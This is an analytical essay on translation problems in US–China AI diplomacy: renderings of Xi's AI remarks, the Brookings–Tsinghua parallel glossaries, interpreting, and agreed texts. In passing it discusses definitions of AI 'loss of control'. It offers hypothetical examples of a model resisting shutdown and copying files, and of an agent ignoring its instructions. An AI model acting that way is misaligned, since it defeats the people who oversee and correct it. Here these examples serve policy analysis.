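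| Chinese | CSET | CSIS | Xinhua's English |
|---|---|---|---|
| xinxing juguo tizhi (新型举国体制, "new-type whole-nation system") | "new structure for leveraging national capabilities" | "new national system" | "new system for mobilizing the resources nationwide" |
| jianguan (监管), in the session's topic | "supervision" | "supervision" | "regulation" |
| qiansuo weiyu (前所未遇, "never before encountered"), of risks | "unprecedented" | "unprecedented" | "not seen before" |
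| guoji gonggong chanpin (国际公共产品, "international public product") | "international public good" | "international public good" | "global public good" |
| zhineng honggou (智能鸿沟, "intelligence gulf") | "intelligence rift" | "intelligence divide" | "AI divide" |
| zuohao keji jinrong wenzhang (做好科技金融文章, "write the technology-finance essay well") | "do a good job of writing S&T financing documents" | "improve technology finance design" | "better leverage the role of sci-tech financing" |

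Some of these differences are plain errors or near misses. The Chinese in the last row is an idiom for making good use of something, but CSET translated it literally, so Xi appears to be calling for better paperwork. Readers could mistake "intelligence rift" for a quarrel between spy agencies. CSIS's "new national system" omits the idea that the state mobilises the whole country's resources.

CSET's version also omits a sentence, included in the other two, in which Xi admits to weaknesses in basic theory and core technologies. It goes straight from China's "comprehensive and systematic leap" in AI to the need to "face disparities head-on", without saying what the disparities are. This makes the leadership sound more confident than it does in the Chinese. Murphy both translated and edited this text, whereas two parties had worked on the chatbot standard for five weeks. The speed and the lack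 of a second reader may explain the omission.

Xinhua translated the same Chinese verb in two ways in its English reports. *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025), dated 27 April, says China should "uphold" self-reliance. A fuller version published two days later says China should "achieve" it, which implies that it hasn't done so yet. The Chinese verb, jianchi (坚持, "to persist in"), is closer to "uphold".

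Eight specialists discussed the remarks in a DigiChina forum, Webster and Loke's *Xi’s Message to the Politburo on AI*, and at least two of their arguments depend partly on English wording. Scott Singer of Carnegie wrote that Xi had borrowed the phrase "global public good" directly from statements such as the one that scientists in the International Dialogues on AI Safety issued in Venice in 2024. The idea may well have travelled between the two communities, but the phrase is weak evidence of direct borrowing. In Chinese, Xi said "international" rather than "global", and Chinese diplomats had long used "international public good" for projects such as the Belt and Road. Xi also applied the phrase to AI itself, whereas the Venice scientists applied it to AI safety. And the Shanghai AI Laboratory had already published a report on "AI Safety as Global Public Goods" in July 2024, before the Venice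 meeting.

Johanna Costigan of the Paulson Institute, a think tank, quoted CSET's translation of a line about using AI to lead "a paradigm shift in scientific research". Costigan connected this with the "paradigm shifts" that AI developers talk about when models suddenly improve, and concluded that Chinese policymakers tacitly support AGI, as long as it is useful and reasonably safe. But the Chinese line refers to a shift in how scientists do research, not in AI. CSIS and Xinhua both use the "transformation of scientific research paradigms", which is less likely to suggest that connection. Costigan also found broader uses of the phrase in the People's Daily, so the argument doesn't rest on this sentence alone.

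Singer called Xi's words on "unprecedented risks and challenges" his most direct acknowledgement of AI safety concerns so far. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI thought it was the first time the leadership had described AI risks as unprecedented. "Unprecedented" is a fair translation, but it is stronger than Xinhua's "not seen before". The English word often suggests that something is very large, while the Chinese phrase mainly means that nobody has encountered it before.

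Wagner and Zhou's better evidence, which doesn't depend on an adjective, is that the summary devotes a whole paragraph to risk, which is unusual in such a document, and calls for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Wagner and Zhou judged that Xi was amplifying existing policy rather than changing it, while Singer expected regulatory action soon. Eleven months later, very similar wording appeared in the Five-Year Plan. But *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* notes that the only specific risks in the plan are "data abuse, deepfakes, and privacy breaches", which fits Wagner and Zhou's reading better than Singer's.

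Webster's notes to the forum also show that the English translation of Xi's formula for AI changed while the Chinese stayed the same. In 2018 DigiChina translated it as "secure, reliable, and controllable", but in 2025 the contributors wrote "safe" instead of "secure". Someone who compared only the English versions would think Xi had changed his wording. "Secure" may have been right in 2018, since Sheehan thinks leaders then used the formula mostly about national security and sovereign control.

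Webster also translates zizhu kekong (自主可控), the phrase for technology that doesn't depend on foreigners, more clearly than most translators. DigiChina usually translates zizhu as "independent" or "indigenous", whereas CSET, CSIS and Xinhua all use the misleading "autonomous" or "autonomously". Xinhua is a state news agency, so a negotiator couldn't avoid the problem by quoting the official English.

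### Does selection distort more than wording?

The forum's contributors worked from the same short text, and most of their disagreement came from which part they emphasised. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society quoted the passage on chips and concluded "game on for AI supremacy". Singer quoted the passage on risk. Helen Toner of CSET was struck that Xi didn't mention large language models, agents or AGI. Outside the forum, the newsletter Sinocism saw more bad news for the chipmaker Nvidia, and Reuters put self-reliance in its headline, *Xi calls for AI self-reliance amid tariff war with United States* (2025). One of the six paragraphs that Xinhua gives to Xi's speech is about risk, so a reader could honestly come away with either impression.

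Translators also choose which documents to translate. CSIS publishes its criteria, which include an author's affiliations, how often others cite a document, and whether it gives the official line or a new argument. The Center for Strategic Translation looks for texts of "historic or strategic value". These criteria suit readers in government, but they favour prominent institutions and strategic subjects. For example, CSIS translated parts of *100 Questions for Study and Guidance*, an official study guide to the plenum published by Study Press and Party Building Books Publishing Press. The subjects it chose included military reform, supply chains and soft power.

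Ding lets readers vote on what he translates. They overwhelmingly chose the CAICT report, although he had hoped for an article called "The People who Resist AI". English readers therefore got another policy document from a government institute instead of a piece about Chinese people who don't want the technology. This is only one example, but if readers usually vote this way, they could learn a lot about Chinese AI frameworks and very little about Chinese public opinion.

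Selection is also harder to correct. Anyone with the CSIS text can find the sentence missing from CSET's translation in a few minutes, but people who read only English sources won't know about a document that nobody translated. Concordia AI's count of all 30 mentions of AI in the Five-Year Plan is a good safeguard within a single document, because it lets readers see that the plan's discussion of AI is mostly about using it in the economy. None of these organisations seems to have compared what it translates with everything it could have translated, so the size of the distortion is unknown.

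Anquan, which can mean either "safety" or "security", is probably the main exception, because it appears in nearly every document on the subject. If translators write "security", people who work on AI safety may never open the text.

Machine translation, which is already in use, could reduce the problem of selection by making it cheap to translate far more. The Chinese business magazine Caixin published its *Third Plenary Session Analysis* (2024) in English "via AI translation", with a warning about possible inaccuracies. CSET's Scout service uses "automated and manual processes" to tag Chinese articles on technology and summarise them in English, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation*. Scout also lists articles recommended by its editors, which have included the Chinese summary of the Politburo session.

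These examples show that publishers use machine translation, but not how accurately it translates policy terms. A reader gets less warning from a program that translates anquan as "safety" without comment than from Murphy's note, although a user can ask a modern model to explain the alternatives. Machine translation is also useful for checking human translations, since a reader who knows no Chinese could run CSET's archived original through a program and notice that Xi had admitted to weaknesses.

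## Glossaries built by the two sides of a dialogue

People in a dialogue can ask each other what a word means, which a translator working alone usually can't do. Since 2023 the American and Chinese experts in the Brookings and Tsinghua dialogue have been writing down their answers. Each team writes its own glossary, and readers can compare the two. Most earlier groups with the same problem tried to agree on a single text.

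### From one joint glossary to two parallel ones

The basic reason for the project was that, without shared definitions, the experts couldn't understand precisely what the other side thought about the most important questions. Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense who leads the American team, explained this in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025). Dong Ting of Tsinghua CISS added that everyone agreed on the need to manage risks but kept returning to the question of which risks they meant. Some of the risks people raised were familiar cybersecurity problems that AI had made larger.

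The two teams founded a working group on terminology at their seventh round, and CISS reports that the group held its first meeting by video on 10 August 2023. The experts drafted a table of contents and agreed that each side would explain the entries in its own words. At the second meeting, on 19 September, they discussed 25 entries that both sides had proposed. They still planned to publish a "US-China joint glossary" (CISS, 2023).

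By the following spring the two teams were describing the work differently. In CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024), the Chinese team wrote that it had proposed 64 terms and the Americans 42, and that 25 had achieved "joint interpretation". (It dated these figures to February 2023, six months before the working group first met, but presumably meant 2024.) Brookings explained that for the first six terms, the experts had compared official definitions instead of seeking a lowest-common-denominator definition to share. The two sides had probably just explained the same 25 terms to each other, though someone who read only the Chinese team's report might think they had agreed on 25 definitions.

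Neither team has said publicly why it gave up the single text. Time may have been one reason. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua CISS said that the glossary of the five nuclear-weapon states had encouraged the experts but had taken ten years of difficult discussions. The parallel glossaries took just over a year. An agreed definition would also have had little authority, since none of the experts speaks for a government.

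Both teams published glossaries on 30 August 2024, each with 26 entries under nearly identical headings covering weapons, unmanned vehicles, AI technology, military command, and relations between people and machines. In Munich in February 2025, each team defined nine of the 20 proposed risk terms. The American nine, which Brookings added on 15 March, include strategic stability, dual-use technology, and intentional and unintentional escalation. On 20 January 2026 the Americans added one term, loss of control, and Tsinghua CISS posted its own paper on it the same day.

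The project has therefore gone from 26 terms to nine to one. The later terms, such as "loss of control," are harder to define than earlier ones such as "underwater drone." But at least ten of the 20 terms from Munich still have no entry in the American glossary.

### Where the definitions come from

The American experts took most of their definitions from government publications, such as the Defense Department's dictionary of military terms, its directives on weapons, and a 2021 report by a commission that advised Congress on AI. Where they found no official definition, they used think-tank papers or wrote their own. They state that "in no case are definitions offered as official or authoritative" and that official policy will override their definitions.

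According to the English text from Tsinghua CISS, the Chinese experts used a wider range of sources, including the army's dictionary of military terms, a military encyclopaedia, national technical standards, textbooks, and a paper that China submitted to the United Nations. They compiled their definition of "intelligent weapons" from 20 years of Chinese scholars' views. They call the whole document "interim findings".

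This difference partly reflects how much each government publishes. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, who designs war games for the dialogue, said that the United States had published and discussed its policies on military AI, while the experts were still waiting for comparable statements from China. A team whose government has not published a definition has to find a substitute.

For example, the American entry on autonomous weapons defines a weapon as autonomous if, once switched on, it can select and attack targets without further help, even if an operator can override it. The Chinese entry comes mostly from China's UN paper and is an argument about policy. It states that autonomy raises no humanitarian concern if a system only gathers intelligence, that a general ban could weaken countries' legitimate defences, and that governments should prohibit only "unacceptable" systems.

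Suppose a ship's gun shoots down incoming missiles by itself while a sailor watches, ready to switch it off. Under the American entry, the gun is an autonomous weapon. A reader of the Chinese entry could guess that China would oppose banning the gun, but not whether China would call it autonomous.

Official definitions can also contradict each other within one country. The American glossary includes a definition of unmanned systems from the standards institute NIST that excludes missiles, but it also includes the Defense Department's definition of a guided missile, which begins "An unmanned vehicle". Brookings notes the conflict in a footnote. If two governments agreed to warn each other about accidents with unmanned systems, American officials could disagree among themselves about whether a stray cruise missile counted.

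### When one side has no such term

Sometimes a heading in the shared list means little in one of the two military traditions, so experts from that side offer the closest concept they have.

| Heading | American entry | Chinese entry |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of command | The succession of officers through which command passes | Zhihui guanxi (指挥关系, "command relationship"), a line of authority from the top to the basic combat unit |
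| Decision point | "A point in space and time" at which a commander or staff expect to make a key decision | Dingxia juexin (定下决心, "to settle one's resolve"), a commander's decision on what the troops will do |
| Intelligent weapons | A definition of "intelligence" in unmanned systems, but not of an intelligent weapon | Weapons whose AI, sensors and automation let them make some decisions themselves |
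| Chain of decision | Steps that US forces follow in choosing and checking targets | Steps in a task that an AI system carries out, from identifying a target to starting again |

The American military uses "command relationship" for matters such as how much authority a commander has over a unit borrowed from another commander, so the term is not a safe substitute for "chain of command". According to the Chinese entry, a command relationship can change with the needs of an operation, which makes confusion more likely. An American who heard that AI must not disturb "command relationships" could easily think of arrangements for borrowed units, when the Chinese speaker meant the whole line of authority.

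The entries for "decision point" differ more. Suppose that under a navy's blockade plan, the commander will decide whether to fire if enemy ships cross a certain line on Thursday. The American decision point is that line on that Thursday, which the staff can mark on the plan in advance. The Chinese term, dingxia juexin, refers to the act of deciding. The commander receives an order, works out what the superior intends, judges the situation and makes up their mind.

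This could matter if the two countries agreed that a human must be in charge at every decision point. American officers might comply by putting a person at each moment marked on the plan but leave unexpected decisions to software. Chinese officers might instead have the commander make the main decision on the operation and leave later ones to software. The Chinese experts reduce this risk by calling theirs only "a similar concept", so an American reader knows to ask how the two differ.

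For "intelligent weapons" and "chain of decision", it was the Americans who had no standard definition, so they filled in the entries with related material. Under "chain of decision", they quote targeting doctrine that hardly mentions AI, while the Chinese experts describe what an AI system does at each step. The two teams were describing different things, so the contrast between their entries is not evidence that China wants to give targeting to machines and the United States doesn't.

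### Errors between the Chinese and English versions

Tsinghua CISS publishes its glossaries in Chinese and English, and the two versions sometimes differ. The slip "Without insufficient management" in Li Qiang's paper on loss of control, which reverses the Chinese, is easy to spot. The original Chinese text of the 2024 glossary, also from Tsinghua CISS, differs from its English version in ways that readers of one language won't notice:

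- In English, "command relationship" is the Chinese term "most similar" to a chain of command. In Chinese, a chain of command simply "is called" (称, cheng) a command relationship, so Chinese readers don't learn that the match is only approximate.
- The heading for "meaningful human control" uses you mudi de (有目的的, "purposeful"), although you yiyi de (有意义的, "meaningful") is the more usual translation. An officer who approves every target without looking acts purposefully, but few people would call that meaningful control.
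- In English, an acceptable autonomous weapon must "allow human intervention at any time". In Chinese, humans must be able to halt it (中止, zhongzhi) at any time. A drone that an operator can redirect but not stop might pass the English test and would fail the Chinese one.
- In Chinese, humans give the "final" (最后, zuihou) confirmation before a strike. The English leaves out "final". This makes the glossary look inconsistent, because under "chain of decision" the AI system also confirms the target. The Chinese makes sense if the machine checks first and a person checks last.

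The Chinese version also shows that "manageable", an odd word in the English text of China's UN paper on autonomous weapons, stands for kekong (可控, "controllable"). The paper therefore uses the standard formula of Chinese technology policy.

Errors like these are common in translated documents, but they matter more in a glossary, which people consult to learn exactly what the other side means. The American team could catch most of them by having someone independently translate the Chinese text and compare the results before publication.

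### Earlier designs

Other groups have tried at least four alternatives to the parallel method of writing a glossary: matching translations, agreeing on definitions, voting on a standard, and letting one group of authors define terms for everyone.

| Glossary | Number of terms | Procedure | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-Chinese nuclear security glossary, 2008 | About 1,000 | Scientists from both countries agreed on translations | It remains a reference work |
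| US-Russian cybersecurity terms, 2011 and 2014 | 20, then 20 more | Experts agreed on one definition for each term | The work ended as relations broke down |
| Glossary of the five nuclear-weapon states, 2015 and 2022 | More than 200 in the first edition | Experts from the five governments agreed on the entries | It reached a second edition |
| EU-US AI taxonomy, 2023 and 2024 | 65, then 13 more | Experts from both sides agreed on definitions, then asked the public for comments | The experts amended 24 terms within a year |
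| ISO/IEC 22989, 2022 | More than 100 | National standards bodies commented on drafts and voted | European and Chinese standards bodies use it |
| Brookings and Tsinghua glossaries, since 2024 | 26, then 9, then 1 | Each team writes its own definitions | The teams are still adding to them |

The 2008 glossary is the closest to a dictionary. The arms control committee of the US National Academy of Sciences and a group of Chinese arms control scientists had been meeting for nearly 20 years, and found that they sometimes misunderstood each other's nuclear terms. They produced a list that readers can search from either language. Such a list works well when both sides already have the concept and need only the right word. It would not have helped with "decision point", which already has a literal Chinese translation, juecedian (决策点). The Chinese experts use juecedian as their heading, then explain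 that the nearest Chinese concept is a different one.

The cybersecurity terms came from the EastWest Institute, an American think tank, and Moscow State University. The main difficulty resembled the one with anquan. Russian officials talk about "information security", which can include protecting a society from harmful ideas, while Americans usually mean the protection of computers and data. To avoid this problem, the experts treated "cyber" as one part of a larger information space and agreed on definitions within that part.

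Agreement on those terms did not lead to agreement on conduct. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, and in 2018 the two governments backed rival groups on the subject at the United Nations. Lu Chuanying, who works on cybersecurity as well as AI, gave a likely reason at the Brookings event. Governments spent a lot of time on rules for responsible behaviour in cyberspace, but couldn't verify whether anyone kept them, so they accused each other. A better definition of "cyberattack" doesn't solve this problem, because it doesn't identify who carried out an attack.

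The glossary of the five nuclear-weapon states had the advantage that their governments took part in making it. In January 2022, the same year as the second edition, the five also jointly declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Russia invaded Ukraine the next month and soon made nuclear threats. The glossary shows that rival governments can agree on hundreds of technical terms, but it gives little reason to expect that they will then act with restraint.

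The EU and the United States had an easier task, since they were allies and worked mostly in English. Their experts published the first edition of the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence* in May 2023, and the European Commission then collected public comments until 24 November. Within a year of the first edition, the second added 13 terms and amended 24, more than a third of the original definitions. The new terms included "prompt" and "deep fakes", and the amended ones included "machine learning", "trustworthy AI" and "human-centric AI", according to Knowledgespeak, a trade publication. Agreed texts on AI evidently need frequent revision even between allies, and rivals would have to negotiate each change.

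### Standards and the International AI Safety Report

ISO/IEC 22989, the international standard for AI concepts and terms, covers mostly technical vocabulary. Both the American and the Chinese standards bodies belong to the committee that wrote it. China published its own standard, GB/T 41867, on 12 October 2022, about three months after the international one. The Chinese standard took effect on 1 May 2023 and is voluntary, as the T in its number indicates.

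The two countries already had a common definition for some terms in the dialogue. The Chinese team took its definition of machine learning from GB/T 41867, which describes a process that adjusts a model's parameters by computation so that the model's behaviour reflects data or experience. This is almost word for word the definition in ISO/IEC 22989. The Americans instead quoted the Defense Department, which describes algorithms that "improve automatically through experience". The two definitions mean much the same thing, but a reader might look for a disagreement that isn't there. The preference for government sources made the glossaries look more different than they needed to.

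Standards can also be mistranslated. ISO/IEC 22989 says that explaining why a system did something doesn't mean arguing that its choice was the best one. The English version of the Chinese glossary quotes this correctly, with the words "necessarily optimal". The Chinese version has shixian biyao de youyue texing (实现必要的优越特性, "achieving the necessary superior characteristics"), which is very hard to understand. The Chinese experts cite both ISO/IEC 22989 and GB/T 41867 for this entry, so the mistake may have come from GB/T 41867 rather than from them.

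Standards committees are less useful for defining terms such as "strategic stability", which only governments and their militaries use. Companies and laboratories need to know what "training data" means in order to do business, so they have a reason to use the standard definition. Two militaries that interpret "escalation" differently are under no comparable pressure to adopt a standard definition.

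The glossary in the International AI Safety Report covers more of the disputed safety terms. Its definitions are written for the report itself, and no government has to adopt them. In the 2025 edition, a loss-of-control scenario is one in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. This definition is stricter than the Chinese experts' definition, which also covers a system that fails to follow human intentions. According to the entry on alignment, the values in question may be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole.

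Delegates from many countries could use these definitions as a neutral starting point. The Chinese version of Bengio and colleagues' summary lists an advisory panel with members nominated by 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD. China's member was the AI scientist Zeng Yi. But nominating an adviser is not the same as accepting a definition, and a diplomat who disliked one could say that scientists, not governments, wrote it.

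### Did the glossaries change later talks?

The dialogue's experts had settled on the principle of human control of nuclear weapons by April 2024, four months before the Brookings and Tsinghua glossaries came out, so publication can't explain their agreement. Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation helps to pay for the dialogue, made the strongest claim for the glossaries in January 2025, when he said that progress on the issue "came from the publication of a common glossary". Biden and Xi did announce their understanding 11 weeks after publication, but none of the 26 entries is about human control of nuclear weapons. The working group's discussions may have helped less directly.

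Participants' accounts are better evidence, although participants have an interest in the project's success. Dong said the experts discussed "meaningful human control" both to define it and to learn how their technical traditions and security cultures shaped each side's view. Terminology also gave them something to discuss when other subjects had become too difficult. This is plausible, and it would be a benefit even if no official read the glossary.

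Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue on the American side, said the two teams exchanged memos on various topics before the early rounds. He thought the ones about how AI systems fail had the most effect. People who wanted to deploy military AI quickly could argue that the other country didn't understand the dangers and would rush ahead anyway. The memos weakened that argument by showing much more of what the other side knew than a definition of "neural network" would have.

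The failed government talks of May 2024 are weak evidence for or against the glossaries, because they took place before the glossaries came out. Ryan Hass of Brookings called the meeting "shambolic" in the institution's *From Geneva* (2026). He blamed poor preparation, which left the two sides with different expectations of the agenda and of what they would achieve. Definitions might have prevented some confusion, but the diplomats mainly needed to agree beforehand on what to discuss. Hass and his colleague David Edelman said the unofficial dialogue survived because of mutual interest, and did not mention the glossaries.

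Other specialists also rank terminology fairly low. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked leaders in industry, government and civil society what the field of AI security needed most. Harmonised terminology was one of the priorities, but not one of the ten they rated most important. James Lewis, a former American negotiator, said at an event in October 2026 that differing perceptions of risk and a lack of data were obstacles to AI arms control (China Daily, *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue*, 2026). Parallel definitions could clarify those perceptions but wouldn't supply the missing data.

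Critics often object that parallel glossaries record differences without settling them. Hass answers that the dialogue aims to clarify what each side thinks, not to find the least that both can accept. That is reasonable for scholars, who can't settle anything on behalf of their governments. This approach also shows disagreements that a vague shared definition would hide.

The history of the term "loss of control" strengthens the objection. The experts used scenarios to discuss the term in Dubai in November 2025, according to CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025). Each side published its definition in January. Three weeks later, in Munich, they were again clarifying terms related to loss of control, according to CISS (2026). The published definitions may have improved that discussion, or the experts may have repeated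 the earlier one. CISS doesn't report whether anyone's view changed.

Scenarios offer a fairly simple way to test whether the glossaries work. The teams could write ten short cases, such as an agent that ignores its instructions for an hour but stops when someone orders it to. Each expert would decide which cases count as a loss of control and predict the other team's answers, once before reading the other side's definition and once after reading both. If the predictions were much better the second time, the glossaries would have worked, even if the two teams still disagreed.

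When both governments have to act on the same word, it isn't enough for each to predict the other's answer. They will have to do this with the new channel for AI incidents, and the American glossary has no entry for "incident". Two parallel definitions would be a useful start, because they would show which events only one side expects to report. But officials on duty need to know whether to report an event, so the governments would eventually have to agree on a single list of events that count.

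## Interpreters, English and the wording of agreed texts

Experts can spend months on one glossary entry, but an interpreter in a meeting may have only a few seconds to choose a word.

Suppose American and Chinese officials meet to design the new channel for AI incidents, and a Chinese official proposes that each side report any serious anquan shijian (安全事件, "anquan event"). The interpreter could say "safety incident" or "security incident", and chooses "security" because the previous speaker was talking about hackers. An American note-taker copies the phrase into the English draft. When Chinese translators turn the draft into Chinese, they write anquan shijian, which is what their colleague said, so the Chinese delegation sees nothing to correct. The Americans now think the channel is for attacks, while the Chinese think it also covers malfunctions. Translating a text back into the original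 language is a common check, but it would not reveal this misunderstanding.

### Two ways to interpret a meeting

In consecutive interpretation, the speaker stops every few minutes and the interpreter translates the passage from notes. The meeting takes about twice as long, but the interpreter hears the whole passage first and can ask what the speaker meant by anquan. Delegates who know both languages also have time to notice a mistake.

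In simultaneous interpretation, the interpreter sits in a soundproof booth and talks a few seconds behind the speaker. Large conferences use this method because it adds almost no time, but the interpreter can't stop the speaker to ask a question. The work is very tiring, so interpreters usually swap after about half an hour.

Chinese word order makes simultaneous interpreting harder. A Chinese speaker puts the whole description before the noun, so an interpreter may hear about resisting shutdown and copying files before learning that the subject is a model. Large numbers are also difficult because Chinese groups digits in fours, so 70 billion parameters becomes 700 yi (亿, "hundred million"). In a 2018 study by Bart Desmet and colleagues at Ghent University, student interpreters got about 57% of the numbers in speeches right unaided, and about 87% when a screen displayed the numbers. Professionals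 would probably do better, but a wrong number can matter a lot in talks about thresholds. Guo, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging traditional and AI-assisted simultaneous interpreting*, see similar potential in live captions, though they note that there are few studies on training interpreters to use them.

Interpreters can avoid many errors if they get the agenda, speeches, draft text and a list of names in advance. They usually also build their own glossaries. Olivera, in a master's thesis on environmental diplomacy, compared a glossary extracted semi-automatically from interpreted press conferences by China's premiers with one made by ChatGPT. A glossary isn't enough for "anquan", because "safety" and "security" are both correct translations. The delegations would need to tell the interpreter what to do when the meaning is unclear, for example to say "anquan" aloud and let the chair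 ask which is meant.

Without such an instruction, interpreters use their own judgment. *Beyond linguistic fluency* (University of Illinois, 2026) is an interpreter's account of a NATO summit where a speaker made a slip of the tongue and the interpreter translated what the speaker meant rather than what they said. That was probably right for a speech, but it would be riskier in a negotiation, because if the interpreter guessed wrong, neither side would know there had been a guess.

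### When everyone speaks English

Unofficial dialogues can avoid interpreters by working in English. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), a guide for organisers, notes that AI experts in China often know English well. But choosing participants partly for their fluency would exclude some promising people, and bringing translators would make everyone wait. The guide suggests that organisers who use translators find ones who understand machine learning, and that facilitators point out when people are talking past each other. In the incident example, a facilitator could ask whether the Chinese proposal covers malfunctions.

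China-US Focus says that most participants in recent Track II dialogues on AI have been foreign-policy and military professionals, with few technical experts. The dialogues' subject matter is probably a bigger reason for this than language. Still, requiring good English reduces the number of Chinese engineers who can take part, and engineers are the people most likely to notice a misused technical term.

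The Chinese team in the Brookings dialogue partly avoids this problem. Xiao Qian said at a Brookings event in January 2025 that the team draws on roughly 30 experts, who can't always attend but contribute in other ways and hold their own meetings, so a specialist with weak English can still influence what the team says. At the same event, Chris Meserole said that much of the trust between the teams came from dinners and side conversations. A person who depends on an interpreter probably misses a lot on those occasions.

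Participants don't usually blame English for their difficulties. In a July 2026 Brookings podcast, David Edelman named the lack of trust between the two governments as a core obstacle, and Xiao has mentioned sanctions and political tension. These are probably the most important obstacles. But these panellists all spoke English well enough to take part, and people who are excluded because they don't are unlikely to be asked about the obstacles they face.

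The best figures on the burden of working in English as a non-native speaker come from environmental science. *The manifold costs of being a non-native English speaker in science* (Amano, Ramírez-Castañeda and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 908 environmental scientists of eight nationalities, all of whom had published in English. Among researchers who had published only one English paper, those from countries with low English proficiency, such as Japan and Nepal, took a median of 91% longer than native speakers to read a paper. Those from countries with moderate proficiency, such as Spain and Ukraine, took 47% longer. About 30% of early-career Japanese and Spanish researchers often or always skipped English-language conferences because of the language, and about half avoided giving talks.

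If native speakers need ten minutes to read a revised draft, someone who takes 91% longer needs about 19 minutes. A chair who calls for comments after ten minutes will hear mostly from native speakers.

The survey applies only roughly to AI dialogues. It had no Chinese participants, the figures are the scientists' own estimates, and a senior delegate should read English faster than someone with one published paper. But the extra time non-native speakers needed to prepare a talk didn't shrink as their careers advanced. Amano and colleagues also left out anyone who had never published in English, so they probably underestimate how many people the language excludes altogether.

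Technical terms may cause less trouble than ordinary words. *Disadvantages in preparing and publishing scientific papers* reports that Colombian biologists thought an article took them about 97 hours longer to write in English, but that scientific terminology added no difficulty. A Chinese engineer who has read English papers for years probably has little trouble with "gradient descent", a standard training method. "Safety" and "control" are harder because they look like everyday words, and a fluent speaker may not think to ask what they mean.

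### Machines in the meeting

Brookings published an automated transcript of its January 2025 event, with a warning that it had received minimal review. "Human in the loop" became "humor in the loop", "nuclear terms" became "nuclear atoms", and a reference to scaling laws, the rules relating a model's size to its performance, became "scouting lore".

Those mistakes are funny and easy to spot, but others look like normal English. One question in the transcript is about an arms race for "air superiority", a standard military term, but the answers make it clear that the questioner meant AI. Xiao seems to have asked why China and the United States couldn't agree on a glossary as the nuclear powers had, but is transcribed as saying "Why not challenge the U.S."

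A speaker quoted in Shanghai Municipal Government's *Forum* (2024) blamed such errors especially on non-native accents. Accents explain only part of the problem in this transcript, since the American panellists' "AI" also became "air" and their "AGI" became "a guy". Names are garbled too. Digital Watch's *Day 0 Event #172 Major challenges and gaps in intelligent society governance* lists a speaker called "Suf Gongke" and says this is probably Gong Ke, a former president of Nankai University.

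Speech recognition has improved a great deal since then, and *Interpreting without intelligence* (2025) argues that machines may come to match human interpreters and sometimes surpass them. The University of Illinois interpreter insists that AI cannot do diplomatic interpreting because the work depends on context and judgment, but that is too strong for current models, which can draw on a whole glossary and the records of earlier meetings. A caption could display "safety/security" whenever a speaker says anquan. Confidentiality is a better reason for caution, since neither government is likely to want the other country's AI model listening to its delegation.

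Average scores are a poor guide to whether machine interpreting is suitable for negotiations. For the American Translators Association's *Report on WORDLY AI Interpretation* (2025), graders divided speeches into segments of one or two sentences, gave each segment 0, 0.5 or 1, and converted the total to a percentage. A machine that translated 99 of 100 segments perfectly but said "security" instead of "safety" in the other would score at least 99%, even if the delegations were negotiating that sentence. The graders also found significant differences between the machine's written transcript and its spoken output, so a delegate who checked only the transcript could miss an error that listeners had heard.

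### Three ways to write a common text

After the talking, somebody has to write down what the two sides agreed. There are three main ways to do this:

| Method | Example | Advantage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiate in one language, then translate | The US-China communiqué of December 1978 | There is only one text to argue about | Nobody may check the translation until it is too late |
| Negotiate both versions side by side | American and Russian arms control treaties | Lawyers and linguists can compare each change | It takes much longer |
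| Let each side state its own position | The Shanghai Communiqué of 1972 | Neither side has to accept the other's words | The two sides may have agreed on very little |

Unofficial groups often have only a few days to agree on a text. The scientists at the fifth International Dialogues on AI Safety meeting drafted and signed a consensus statement during a three-day conference, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*. The group's first statement appears in Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* under the heading "English statement". The heading implies that there is a version in another language, but it doesn't show which version the signatories negotiated.

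An agreed text can also record the language problem itself. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy* (2025), a consensus document from a meeting in Beijing, says that the two countries use "safety" differently and that 安全 "does not map cleanly" onto American ideas of AI security. Where the two sides see a fact differently, the document can attribute a view to one side, as when it says that Chinese participants described China's export controls on rare earths as a response to American chip restrictions.

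That document's explanation of "AI security" is debatable because it includes loss of control, which many American researchers would call a safety problem. But a reader at least knows to check what the word means. The participants also recommended that the two countries make their model testing methods compatible, which they thought more realistic in the near term than uniform standards. Compatible tests would help even if the disagreement over "safety" and "security" were never resolved.

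Separate readouts are easier still, because the two sides don't have to agree on any wording. But they can also leave it unclear whether the sides reached an agreement, as the two accounts of human control over military AI did in November 2026.

### When both texts are equally valid

A treaty often has more than one authentic text, meaning a language version with legal force of its own. Article 33 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which dates from 1969, sets out what to do if the versions differ:

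1. Each authentic text has equal authority, unless the treaty or the parties say that one of them prevails.
2. A version in any other language is authentic only if the treaty or the parties say so.
3. Readers must presume that the terms mean the same in every authentic text.
4. If a comparison still shows a difference that the ordinary rules of interpretation don't remove, the right meaning is the one that "best reconciles the texts", considering the treaty's object and purpose.

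China is a party to the Convention. The United States has never ratified it but accepts many of its rules as customary law.

The International Court of Justice applied the last rule in 2001, in a case between Germany and the United States. The court had ordered the US government to do everything it could to stop the execution of Walter LaGrand, a German citizen, until the judges had decided the case. Arizona executed him anyway. In English, the court's statute lets it "indicate" measures that "ought to be taken", which sounds like advice. The French text has *doivent être prises*, "must be taken". The judges considered the statute's purpose, which is to let the court settle disputes, and concluded that the court's orders were binding.

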